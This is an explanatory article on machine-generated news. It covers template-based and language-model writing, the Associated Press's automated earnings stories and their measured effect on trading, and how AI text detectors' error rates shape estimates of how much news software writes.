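# Machine-generated financial news and automated content farms: how much of the news supply software produces

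## How software writes news, and what a share of the news means

Automated journalism is the use of software to write news stories. By around 1970, weather forecasters had programs that assembled forecasts from stock phrases, and in the 2000s financial data companies were selling machine-written headlines to traders. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its stories on company earnings in 2014. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a website could fill it with passable news prose at almost no cost. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the news supply is machine-generated.

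Estimates of how much AI writes differ widely. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, found signs of AI writing in about 9% of newspaper articles. Graphite, a marketing agency, estimated in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that AI writes about half of new English-language articles on the web. Both can be right, because the two teams studied different collections of articles and used different thresholds for calling an article machine-written. Knowing what the software does helps show how much those differences matter.

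### Templates and language models

In template-based generation, people write sentences with gaps, and rules fill the gaps with figures from a database. Diakopoulos (2019), in *Automating the News*, compares the simplest systems to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. More elaborate systems first select and order the facts, then choose words and sentence patterns, and finally handle grammar, such as plurals and verb endings.

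Most of the editorial work happens before the first story appears. A business reporter can judge roughly when a company's results are far from what analysts expected, but software needs a number. According to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, AP had to set exact ranges for a large or a small gap, which the program uses to choose its words and to decide whether a disappointing result belongs in the headline. An AP executive quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Deconstructing stories* described starting from the finished story and working backwards through the branches for earnings that go up, go down or stay flat.

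An invented company, Harrow Tools, shows the mechanism. Its row in the database might look like this:

| Company | Quarter | Profit per share | Analysts' average forecast | Profit per share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow Tools | Second | $0.42 | $0.38 | $0.35 |

One rule divides the surprise by the forecast: (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.38, or about 10.5%. If the answer is above 5%, the program writes "beat"; if it is below −5%, "fell short of"; anything in between gets "came in close to". Another rule compares the profit with last year's and picks "up from" or "down from". Out comes:

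> Harrow Tools on Tuesday reported second-quarter profit of 42 cents per share, up from 35 cents a year earlier. The result beat Wall Street's forecast of 38 cents.

The next row yields the next company's story, and the thousandth costs no more effort than the second.

A language model works without prepared sentences. It is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes new text word by word, each word chosen as a likely continuation of everything before it. Given the same row and a request for a short news item, it might produce:

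> Harrow Tools topped forecasts in the second quarter, earning 42 cents a share as demand for its cordless drills held up. Analysts had expected 38 cents.

This reads better, but it makes a claim about drills that isn't in the row. The usual term in the field for a fabricated claim, one that no source supports, is "hallucination". Earnings stories very often give a reason for the result, so a reason is likely to come next even when the row doesn't contain one.

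A publisher can also skip the row, give the model Harrow's press release or a competitor's article about it, and ask for a new version. This removes the need for a database, rules and a programmer, which together had kept automation within fairly large organisations. In *On Controlled Change*, a study of Dutch newsrooms, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) observe that people outside the profession can now make news-like material at unprecedented speed and scale.

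### How each method goes wrong

A template cannot invent details, but it will present any bad data it receives as fact. The *Los Angeles Times* program Quakebot drafts a story whenever the US Geological Survey issues an earthquake alert. In May 2015, sensors in northern California picked up tremors from Japan and Alaska, and the Survey mistakenly reported them as three Californian earthquakes of magnitude 4.8 to 5.5. Quakebot drafted a story on each one. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) recounts that the editor who was supposed to check the drafts trusted the software and published them.

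An automated story can also be wrong when its data are correct, if the software's rules don't fit the case. In July 2015 an automated AP story reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since January. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and nobody had written a rule for splits. Someone who had owned one share since January now had seven, each worth 29% of the January price, so the investment had doubled to about 203% of its January value.

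Bad data seems to be the more common of the two problems. Columbia Journalism Review described a project that automated news about election polls, where most errors in the finished texts came from the source data. An editor can at least trace such mistakes to a row of data or a rule in the software, and one repair corrects every later story.

Text from a language model often can't be traced back to a row of data. One version may attribute Harrow's good quarter to drills and the next to cost cuts. In 2019 Diakopoulos expected newsrooms to hesitate over purely statistical text generation because its errors are unpredictable. That was a fair guess for supervised newsrooms, but other publishers hesitated less. An AI detector is a classifier that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that a detector had labelled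 AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second, typically an invented quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event. Some of that gap may reflect the publishers more than the software, since a paper that prints unedited machine text probably does less checking overall.

### From spelling check to unattended article

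A language model could contribute to Harrow's story in many ways without writing all of it. A reporter might run a finished draft through a grammar checker, ask for a headline, have the text translated or cut by half, or supply notes and edit the model's draft. At the other extreme, a script sends the press release to a model and posts the output without anyone reading it first.

Working journalists seem to use AI more often for the lighter tasks. Russell and colleagues cite a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey, mostly about the global south and emerging economies, in which over half of the journalists used AI to edit their work and about a third to generate text directly. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon, told Axios that human and machine writing are now "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy" (*AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

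Any yes-or-no count has to draw a line somewhere in this range, and researchers who study readers' reactions face the same problem. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an eye-tracking study, drew it in a sensible place, with one notice for an AI tool that helped with structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking, and another for a tool that drafted substantial portions of the article. But in the experiment for *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), ChatGPT produced even the "low AI involvement" articles, under instructions to make only very small changes to an existing news story. Those articles are human if classified by whose sentences they are, but entirely machine-made if classified by what produced the final file.

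Russell and colleagues suggest that newspaper editors publish their own rules on AI use. These might allow grammar and style edits without disclosure, require disclosure for summaries and deeper rewrites, and ban fully generated articles. A detector is of limited help in enforcing such rules because it analyzes only the published wording. When it labels an article "mixed", it has found some passages that look human-written and others that look AI-written. Editors cannot tell from this label whether the model polished the reporter's draft or the reporter polished the model's.

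### What goes on top of the fraction, and what goes underneath

The share of news that is machine-written depends on which articles count as machine-written and which articles make up the total. The 9% figure for American newspapers combines the 5.2% of articles that the detector labelled AI-generated with the 3.9% that it labelled mixed, so counting only the first group would give about 5%. Graphite counts articles that are "primarily" AI-generated, which for two of its three detectors means that they contain more machine-written text than human text.

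The denominator is the collection of pages being counted, and the age of those pages alone can more than triple the result. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. A single detector flagged 10% of all the pages in this sample and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The first figure is lower because it includes old pages that no language model could have written. The second is harder to measure because, according to Pew, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so a share of recent pages must be based on far fewer pages or on estimated dates.

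In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) also used Common Crawl and relied mainly on the same detector. They estimated that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English-only pages, the figure was 33%, more than three times Pew's. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and corrected for the detector's errors, whereas Bestvater and colleagues at Pew reported the pages it flagged. It is unclear how much of the gap each choice explains.

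The measured share also depends on which articles researchers can collect, since those form the denominator. Some paywalled sites, where people presumably write most of the articles, block Common Crawl, so web samples may undercount human work. Russell and colleagues started with 6,175 newspaper addresses and could use 1,528, mainly those with a working RSS feed, which automatically lists a site's new articles.

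### A market of one hundred sites

The unit of counting matters at least as much. Suppose a country has 100 news sites. Ninety-five employ reporters and publish 20 articles a day each, 1,900 in all. The other five run on a language model with no editor and publish 400 a day each, 2,000 in all. Articles average 1,000 views on the staffed sites and 10 on the automated ones. Each staffed site also has a model rewrite parts of two articles a day, 190 in all, and these assisted articles have ordinary readership.

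| Denominator | Fully machine-written | Fully machine-written or assisted |
|---|---|---|
| All articles (3,900) | 51% | 56% |
| Articles on staffed sites (1,900) | 0% | 10% |
| Sites publishing at least one such article (100) | 5% | 100% |
| Page views (1.92 million) | 1% | 11% |

Every number in the table is a correct answer to "how much of the news is machine-written?" An audit of the staffed sites gives 10%, and a random sample of new articles gives about half, much like the two published figures.

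The five automated sites would count as AI content farms if they also looked like ordinary news and did not clearly tell readers how they work. They dominate supply, meaning what sites publish, but account for very little exposure, meaning what people see or read. A company that trains language models on web text has reason to care about supply, as does an advertiser whose automated system buys space wherever a page exists. Exposure is the better guide to what voters or investors believe.

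Exposure is also much harder to measure. Graphite did not measure traffic, though it suspects that AI-generated articles get less of it. Visokay and colleagues come closer by using PageRank, which estimates from the links between sites how much time someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. They sorted the web into six tiers by this score. Averaged over 2019 to 2026, the most central tier held 4.2% of pages and 30.2% of exposure, while the least central held 38.0% of pages and 21.3% of exposure. In August 2026, AI text accounted for 11.6% of pages in the most central tier and 27.5% in the least central. Weighting the tiers by exposure instead of by pages would lower the overall AI share from 24% to between 16% and 21%, depending on the middle tiers. This is a much smaller drop than the one from 51% to 1% in the invented market. Random clicking is also only a rough measure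 of reading, since it leaves out search engines, social media and readers' own habits.

### Why finance came first

Newsrooms automated financial stories early because the facts arrive as numbers in known categories, as in Harrow's data row, and data companies make a business of keeping them clean. *Automated Journalism* (Yeung and Dodds, 2024) lists finance and sports among the subjects where automating short, repetitive stories has worked well. But AP found its automated coverage of lower-division college sports harder than expected, because coaches often enter the statistics themselves and nobody checks them strictly.

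Companies also report earnings on dates known in advance, and some customers pay to get the results instantly. Bloomberg and Reuters sell stock traders terminals on which software reads a company's release and almost at once posts a line such as "IBM missed expectations by 0.12: 3.02 versus 3.14." Having an editor check the line first would delay it. Diakopoulos judged finance to be the only field where automation had taken over the whole process, from source document to publication, and thought traders wanted speed enough to accept some errors. Reginald Chua, then an executive editor at Thomson Reuters, said, "You can't compete if you don't automate." The writing itself was not hard to automate, since human reporters had been writing earnings stories to a formula for years.

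Every quarter, reporters cover a few large firms and ignore thousands of smaller ones that file the same kinds of figures. Diakopoulos cites a study of 2,433 companies on US exchanges that had no AP earnings coverage before October 2014. Within a year, about two-thirds of them had received at least one automated story. In AP's coverage, those stories did not replace any written by people.

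## The Associated Press: company earnings stories written from templates

Until the summer of 2014, AP's business reporters wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter, taking figures from press releases and doing the arithmetic by hand. One of them compared the work to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis", according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, a report on a talk by Lou Ferrara, the AP managing editor behind the change. On 30 June 2014, AP announced that software would take over most of these stories and raise the number to as many as 4,400 a quarter. Automated Insights would supply the software and Zacks Investment Research the figures, Colford explained in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*.

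Ferrara had been testing automation since December 2012. The first stories came out in mid-July 2014, and people checked every one, as Beaujon reported in *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. In October AP began sending the stories to its customers without that check. White reported in *Automated earnings stories multiply* that the software was producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter by January 2015. The figure was about 3,700 by that summer, and by late 2015 AP was publishing more than 4,000 earnings stories a quarter.

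### From press release to published story

Inventure Foods, a snack maker in Phoenix, released its third-quarter results at about 8 a.m. on 30 October 2014, and AP's automated story appeared at 10:40. Analysts at Zacks first went through press releases, regulatory filings and share prices to build a feed of the numbers AP had requested, according to a Nieman Reports passage quoted in *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories* (Roush, 2015). Once new figures were in the feed, the Automated Insights program took only seconds to turn them into a story of 150 to 300 words in AP's house style, so most of the wait was presumably for the data.

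The program also had to compare the right numbers. Inventure had made 15 cents per share, more than the 13 cents analysts had expected. But the 15 cents included one-off gains, which analysts usually leave out of their forecasts. Without those gains the profit was 11 cents, so the program compared 11 with 13, and the headline was "Inventure Foods misses Street 3Q forecasts".

A notice at the foot of the story read: "This story was generated by Automated Insights using data from Zacks Investment Research." AP sent the story to the newspapers, broadcasters and websites that use its service, and any of them could cut the notice. Ferrara told Poynter (2014) that he hoped they would keep it but that he couldn't control every customer. Robbie Allen, the chief executive of Automated Insights, said that many of his clients didn't disclose which stories were automated. He thought people read stories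 more critically when they know they are automated, because they want to find the bugs.

Reporters kept covering the largest companies, such as Apple and Google, and AP said nobody lost a job. White puts the saving at about 20% of the time staff had spent on earnings reports. Some press accounts reported this as 20% of all staff time, which would be a much larger saving.

### Counting without a detector

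AP knows which stories its software wrote, so the automated share can be calculated directly rather than estimated from the wording with a detector. The only uncertainty is how much reporters still contributed. According to The Verge Today, about 120 of the 3,000 stories a quarter had some human input in early 2015, either an update or a separate follow-up. A more cautious assumption is that reporters kept writing as many stories as before, which was 300 a quarter by AP's count and about 400 by later researchers' count.

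| Period and assumption | Automated, untouched | Written or updated by reporters | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015, 120 of 3,000 stories had human work | 2,880 | 120 | 96% |
| Early 2015, reporters wrote 300 on top of 3,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 91% |
| Late 2015, reporters wrote 400 of 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 90% |

At least nine in ten AP earnings stories were therefore machine-generated, about ten times the share that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers a decade later. Much of the difference arises because the AP figure covers only one kind of story, chosen because it was easy to automate, and excludes the agency's coverage of subjects such as wars and elections. In 2016 Jim Kennedy, AP's head of strategy, told Nieman Lab that the agency aimed to automate 80% of all its content by 2020. He called the goal "more aspirational than real", and a spokeswoman later conceded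 that it was probably unrealistic.

AP's records also cover only the stories it sends out, so the supply is known almost exactly, but very little is known about how many people see them. Customers republish the stories, sometimes perhaps without the notice, and many websites delete them after some weeks or months. Researchers who tried to count the copies could establish only a minimum.

### What the stories did to trading

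Trading data offer indirect evidence that people read the automated stories. It is normally hard to tell whether investors react to an article or to the event it describes, because editors pick the companies with the biggest news. AP's software covered companies regardless of their news, because automation had made coverage cheap. AP also added companies in stages, roughly from the largest to the smallest, which gave researchers something close to an experiment.

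Accounting researchers Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu used those stages to estimate the effect of the stories. Their published analysis covers 2,268 companies with a median market value of $250 million, from early 2012 to late 2015, according to the Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*. They left out 210 very prominent companies that AP reporters had always covered, because these had a median value of $26.5 billion and were too different from the rest.

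AP began automated coverage of the companies in five waves between October 2014 and the end of 2015, and about a third of the sample received none in that time. For each quarter, the researchers compared companies that already had automated stories with those that did not have them yet or never got them. Suppose trading around Harrow Tools' earnings announcements rises from 100,000 to 120,000 shares once AP's automated coverage begins, while at companies without it trading rises from 100,000 to 108,000. The estimated effect of the stories is the difference between the two increases, 12,000 shares.

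This comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which is not guaranteed when AP chooses the order by size. The researchers compared the trends before coverage began and found them similar in every wave but the last. That wave held 23 companies, about 1% of the sample, and leaving it out made no material difference to the results.

Automated coverage raised abnormal trading volume (trading beyond a share's usual level) by an average of 11% after an earnings announcement. The extra trades most likely came from small investors. Brokers often send small investors' orders to dealers outside the exchanges, who improve the price by a fraction of a cent. Institutions usually trade at whole or half cents, so trades at other fractions of a cent are a rough marker of small investors, but this method misses many of their orders.

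Nieman Lab and IR Magazine's *Automated earnings coverage leads to trading volume increase, says report* reported a 38% rise in trading volume, a figure from a late 2016 draft of the study. By February 2017, when Simmons (2017) described the work for Stanford's business school, the estimate was 11%, which is also the figure that went through journal review. That February version covered 2,433 companies and is the one Diakopoulos cites. The estimate was still 11% after the sample shrank to 2,268, so the smaller sample did not cause the drop. The researchers more likely changed how they measured volume or built the comparison.

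The stories also improved liquidity, which the researchers measured mainly as market depth, the number of shares someone can trade at a given price. If sellers offer 500 Harrow shares at $10.00 and another 500 at $10.10, a buyer who wants 1,000 has to pay more for the second half. In a deeper market, all 1,000 are available at $10.00. Large investors hold back when they suspect that the other side knows something they don't. The researchers think the AP stories eased this worry because investors could attribute a burst of trading to a public article instead of private information.

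They found no effect, good or bad, on price discovery, the speed at which a share price takes in new information. This is unsurprising, because professional traders have the figures within seconds, and the price had usually made its main move by the time AP's story came out hours later.

### Why old news moved trading

Blankespoor offered Simmons two explanations. The stories may introduce a company to casual investors who had never heard of it. They may also make a share easier to own, since an investor who can count on a free summary every quarter doesn't have to read through filings. The 2016 draft's results fit the second explanation fairly well, because trading kept rising for several quarters after coverage began, as if investors were coming to rely on it. AP also had little competition, as *The Wall Street Journal* covered fewer than 1% of American listed companies' earnings announcements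 in those years.

Visibility alone can affect how even professionals trade. In *Front Page News*, Fedyk (2017) compared articles on the front page of Bloomberg's terminals with equally important articles that appeared elsewhere. In the first ten minutes, the front-page articles led to 280% more trading and 180% larger price changes. Bloomberg's readers were seeing fresh news, which may be why prices moved after those articles but not after AP's stories.

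None of this shows that AP's readers made better decisions. Someone who buys Inventure shares at 10:45 pays a price that already reflects the results, and whether the purchase was wise depends on how the shares perform in the following months. The researchers had data on trades but not on readers. "We can't see who's reading these things," Blankespoor said. DeHaan acknowledged that more trading would be undesirable if inexperienced investors were overreacting and making prices more volatile. The researchers saw no sign of added volatility, which is evidence against this but doesn't show whether the new traders gained or lost money.

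### Fewer errors, by the companies' own count

Automated Insights claimed in a January 2015 press release that AP's automated stories contained "far fewer errors" than those by reporters (Poynter, 2015). Philana Patterson, the AP editor who oversaw the project, made the same claim to White. Ferrara told Columbia Journalism Review that about 7% of earnings stories had contained an error before automation and about 1% did afterwards. Neither company was neutral, since AP had invested in Automated Insights. But the claim is plausible for the most common mistakes, because software doesn't mistype a name or swap two digits.

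A lower error rate can still mean more errors in print. Seven percent of 300 stories a quarter is 21, and 1% of 3,700 is 37. Columbia Journalism Review searched the web and found thousands of corrections to Automated Insights stories, mostly over small matters such as the location of a company's headquarters. Many may be duplicates, since AP's customers also republish its corrections.

The July 2015 Netflix story misreported how earnings compared with forecasts, as well as the share price. According to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, its headline said Netflix had missed Wall Street's forecasts, with a profit of 6 cents per share against an expected 32. The 32-cent forecast dated from before the seven-for-one split. Adjusted for the split, it was between 4 and 5 cents, so Netflix had beaten it. The *Los Angeles Times* and CNBC both carried the false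 story, while the shares rose by more than 10%, according to Business Insider's *Humans*. A person at AP also made a mistake about the split that day, though a far smaller one. In Liedtke's *Correction*, the agency admitted that a bylined story had placed the split a week too early.

An automated story can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. On 1 August 2017 the sportswear company Under Armour announced a restructuring, with layoffs and costs of $110 million to $130 million, and its shares fell 10% by the end of the day. AP's automated story reported the quarterly loss and said the results had exceeded expectations. The business journalist Max Frumes, quoted in *What can't be captured by a computer writing earnings stories* (Roush, 2017), pointed out that it did not mention the restructuring. The template evidently had no slot for one. An error rate based on corrections would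 probably miss this omission, though it may matter more to an investor than a wrong headquarters.

### Other publishers, and AP since

*Forbes* automated company news two years before AP did. From 2012 it used software from Narrative Science, a competitor of Automated Insights, to write previews of upcoming earnings. *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that the extra coverage brought *Forbes* a broader audience and more advertising revenue. Automation mainly let *Forbes*, like AP, cover more companies, whereas Bloomberg and Reuters use their automated alerts to compete on speed.

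DeHaan expected software to move from reporting results to interpreting them and even recommending shares. Companies now sell roughly that kind of product. In 2026 Versant, the owner of CNBC, bought StockStory, a platform that uses AI and company data to help investors make decisions, according to TheWrap's *Versant Acquires AI-Powered Financial Insights Firm StockStory*.

AP is moving away from the newspapers that have sustained it since the mid-1800s. In April 2026 it offered buyouts to some of its American journalists as part of that shift, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation*. The journalists' union said more than 120 people received an offer.

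## AI detectors: how they work and how their errors change an estimate

AP knows which of its earnings stories were written by software, but researchers studying other publishers usually have only the published text. They run it through an AI detector and count how many articles it flags. Detectors flag some human-written articles and miss some AI-generated ones. If a detector flags 9% of articles, the true share could be 5%, 9.4% or much higher, depending on how often it makes each kind of error.

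### Perplexity and burstiness

The first popular detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a detector can run a finished text through a model and record the probability of each word in it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities, so it is lower when the words are more predictable. Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". A model would probably continue with "assistant" and almost never with "potato". If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, their perplexity is (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 2.5. If the last word is replaced by one with a probability of 0.0005, the perplexity rises to about 25.

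Edward Tian's detector, GPTZero, treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. It also measured burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies over a document. People tend to mix routine sentences with surprising ones, whereas text from the language models of early 2023 varied less.

This approach can mistake predictable human writing for machine output. Emi and Spero (2024) note in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that perplexity-based detectors fail on the Declaration of Independence because language models have seen it in training. Such detectors might flag a reporter's formulaic earnings story for a similar reason. GPTZero dropped both measures in autumn 2023, although researchers still sometimes describe it as relying on them.

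### Learning from pairs

Pangram and GPTZero are now neural networks that learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. To train Pangram, the detector behind Russell and colleagues' 9% figure, its founders, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, had a language model write a "synthetic mirror" of each human text, on the same topic and of about the same length. A 200-word human story about Harrow Tools' results would be paired with a 200-word AI story about the same results. Without this pairing, the network might learn to recognise subjects or lengths that happened to be more common in the human or the AI texts.

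The two texts in most pairs are easy to tell apart, so after about 40,000 examples of each type, adding more at random hardly improved the classifier. Emi and Spero then ran it on the texts it had not yet seen from their pool of about 28 million human texts, all from 2021 or earlier, and collected the ones it wrongly flagged as machine-generated. They generated mirrors for these hard cases, added both to the training set and trained again, and repeated this until it stopped helping. On news articles kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 0.55% to 0.001%. These are the company's own figures, but outside tests also find very few false positives.

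GPTZero sorts texts into human, AI and mixed. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, explain that when a detector has only two labels, a score of 50% could mean either high confidence that half the text is AI-written or uncertainty about all of it. GPTZero also has a finer label for human text polished by a language model, and it counts such text as AI.

### An independent test

A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), who had no financial tie to the detector companies, measured both errors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Human product reviews averaged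 about 80 words, news articles 460 and novel excerpts 970. All the texts were scored by three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model.

| Detector | Human news wrongly flagged | AI news missed, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.26% | 0% to 1.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.00% | 0% to 1.7% |
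| RoBERTa | 77.75% | 5.7% to 14.3% |

These figures make the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold to give the best result on the same texts. When they instead used a threshold of 0.5 for every type of text, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI text, depending on which model wrote it. At that threshold, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

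The 0.08% false positive rate is also less precise than it looks. It amounts to about one flag in 1,200, but that total apparently counts each of the 300 human news articles four times, once for each model. A detector that made no mistakes on 300 articles could still have an actual false positive rate of nearly 1%.

Short texts are harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human writing, depending on the type. It missed two of nine short news items written by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed four, though nine items are too few for a reliable rate. The one-line alerts on traders' terminals are this short, but AP's automated stories are much longer.

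### Old articles as a check on false flags

People have good reason to distrust detectors. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because it was so inaccurate, and RoBERTa flagged more than three-quarters of the human-written news in Jabarian and Imas's test as AI-generated. Spero told Columbia Journalism Review (*Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, 2026) that people remember "a dozen AI detectors that sucked" and ask why his should be any better. Sceptics can also object that nobody can check a detector's results on most web articles, because nobody knows who wrote them.

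Testing detectors on text published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 avoids much of this problem. Very few people published AI-written articles before then, so nearly every flag is an error, and the share of texts flagged is roughly the false positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%.

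*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which used 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written, so its false-positive rate on similar documents is probably below about 0.03%.

Ordinary web pages give a higher figure. Graphite ran three detectors on 15,700 articles dated from January 2020 to November 2022, and the detectors flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of them. Some of those flags may be correct, since a page dated 2021 may contain text from 2024. Desai and colleagues excluded some supposedly old web texts from their own check because they were machine-translated spam or because someone had added AI-written summaries to them.

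Even 1.8% is far too low to explain the rise since 2022. If detectors were just reacting to bland human prose, they should have flagged plenty of it in 2021 too. Financial writing shows the same pattern. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied GPTZero to posts about shares on two investment platforms. The average probability it assigned to AI authorship was nearly zero in November 2022 and rose afterwards. On their test set of older human posts and AI imitations, GPTZero was right 98% of the time.

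Detectors may do well on old text because they pick up on signs of its age. Desai and colleagues tested this with three general-purpose language models used as detectors. When they changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, no model changed more than four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose, about as many as when they reran the test. This doesn't settle the question for Pangram, which was trained on human writing from no later than 2021. People may since have started to write more like the chatbots they use, and tests on old articles can't show how a detector handles that change.

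### How often AI text gets through

Researchers can't use old articles to measure a detector's false negative rate, which is the share of AI text it misses. They have to generate AI text themselves, and the result depends on which models and prompts they use.

The best detectors do very well on text that a model wrote from scratch. In Desai and colleagues' test, Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written documents. Gemini is a general-purpose Google model, and it was given only a written request to judge who had produced the text. Emi co-wrote the paper, but the result does little to promote Pangram, because a general-purpose model matched it.

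Epoch AI used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write passages of about 500 words. When the request was simple, such as a short story about a lost dog, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to catch. Pangram missed 25% of it and only 1% of the fiction.

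Companies also sell tools that reword AI text to make it look human. After Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one of these tools, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. According to The Decoder, Pangram says version 4 of its detector catches 98.8% of AI text reworded by 13 such tools.

Nakajima and Mizuno found much higher miss rates in text that nobody had tried to disguise. They had 23 versions of language models reduce human abstracts to key points and expand the points back into abstracts, then gave Pangram 400 rewrites from each version. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. A rewrite keeps the human author's content, which probably makes it harder to recognise than text a model writes from scratch.

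The two researchers also trained their own detectors to test how well they catch text from new models. Detectors trained only on output from a company's earlier models usually caught most of the next model's output, but with Muse-Glimmer the detection rate fell from above 99% to 3.8%. The detectors did worst when a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. A publisher that switches models could therefore seem to have stopped using AI.

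### Correcting the observed share

If both error rates are known, the observed share can be corrected. A detector flags most of the AI articles and a few of the human ones, so:

> observed share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives the correction formula:

> true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

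Russell and colleagues observed an AI share of roughly 9% in American newspapers. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram wrongly flags 0.08% of human-written news articles. This example assumes that it also misses 5% of AI articles, which is somewhat worse than its results on plainly prompted text and better than its results on imitated style. An observed share of 9% then implies a true share of (0.09 − 0.0008) / (1 − 0.0008 − 0.05), or about 9.4%. If a different detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones, the same observed share would imply a true share of (0.09 − 0.042) / (1 − 0.042 − 0.006), or about 5.0%.

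| Observed share | False positives 0.08%, false negatives 5% | False positives 4.2%, false negatives 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1.7% | −2.6% |
| 9% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 52.6% | 48.1% |

The second detector should flag about 4.2% of a collection that contains no AI writing. Correcting an observed 1.7% for that error rate gives a negative share, which is impossible, so the result can't be used to estimate how much AI writing there is. It mainly suggests that the 4.2% was measured on texts unlike these. With the first detector, 1.7% is a usable estimate.

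False positives matter most when AI writing is rare, because there are more human articles to misclassify. The choice of detector changes an estimate of 50% by only a few points, but a small error in the assumed false positive rate can greatly change an estimate of 1.7%. If Pangram's true false positive rate on news were 1% instead of 0.08%, the corrected share would drop from 1.7% to 0.7%. A sample of 300 articles can't rule out a 1% rate, but larger checks on other kinds of text make it unlikely.

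### What the formula leaves uncorrected

The formula assumes that the detector's error rates in testing also apply to the articles being counted. If they don't, the estimate can be far off. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed 79.8% of the text written by one model. If all the AI articles came from a model with that miss rate, an observed 9% would mean a true share of about 44%. With the miss rate for GPT-5, it would mean 9.5%. Both rates are for scientific abstracts, and real collections contain the work of many models, so 44% is an extreme case and not an estimate for newspapers. Nobody knows the mix of models behind a collection of news articles, so nobody can calculate the right average miss rate.

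Errors that vary by subject can also distort comparisons. Across all 23 models, Pangram missed 45% of the rewritten health abstracts and 27% of those in the social sciences. If researchers in both fields used AI equally often, those in health would appear to use it less.

Translation can also change a detector's verdict. Russell and colleagues had a language model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and checked them again with Pangram. The verdict stayed the same in 83% of cases, and where it changed, translation hid AI use far more often than it made human writing look machine-generated. But Pangram has reported a slight rise in false positives on human text translated with Google Translate. A machine-translated article could also reasonably count as machine-generated, since software produced its wording.

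Mixed articles don't fit a formula with only two categories. The 9% for newspapers includes mixed labels, which are less reliable than clear AI verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero's "AI" label, but about ten times as many false positives when mixed labels and low-confidence verdicts also count as AI. Pangram's rate also rose considerably when mixed labels were included. Epoch AI saw no mixed verdicts on its 495 human passages, so newer versions may do better. Still, a false positive rate for clear AI verdicts may not apply to a total that includes mixed ones.

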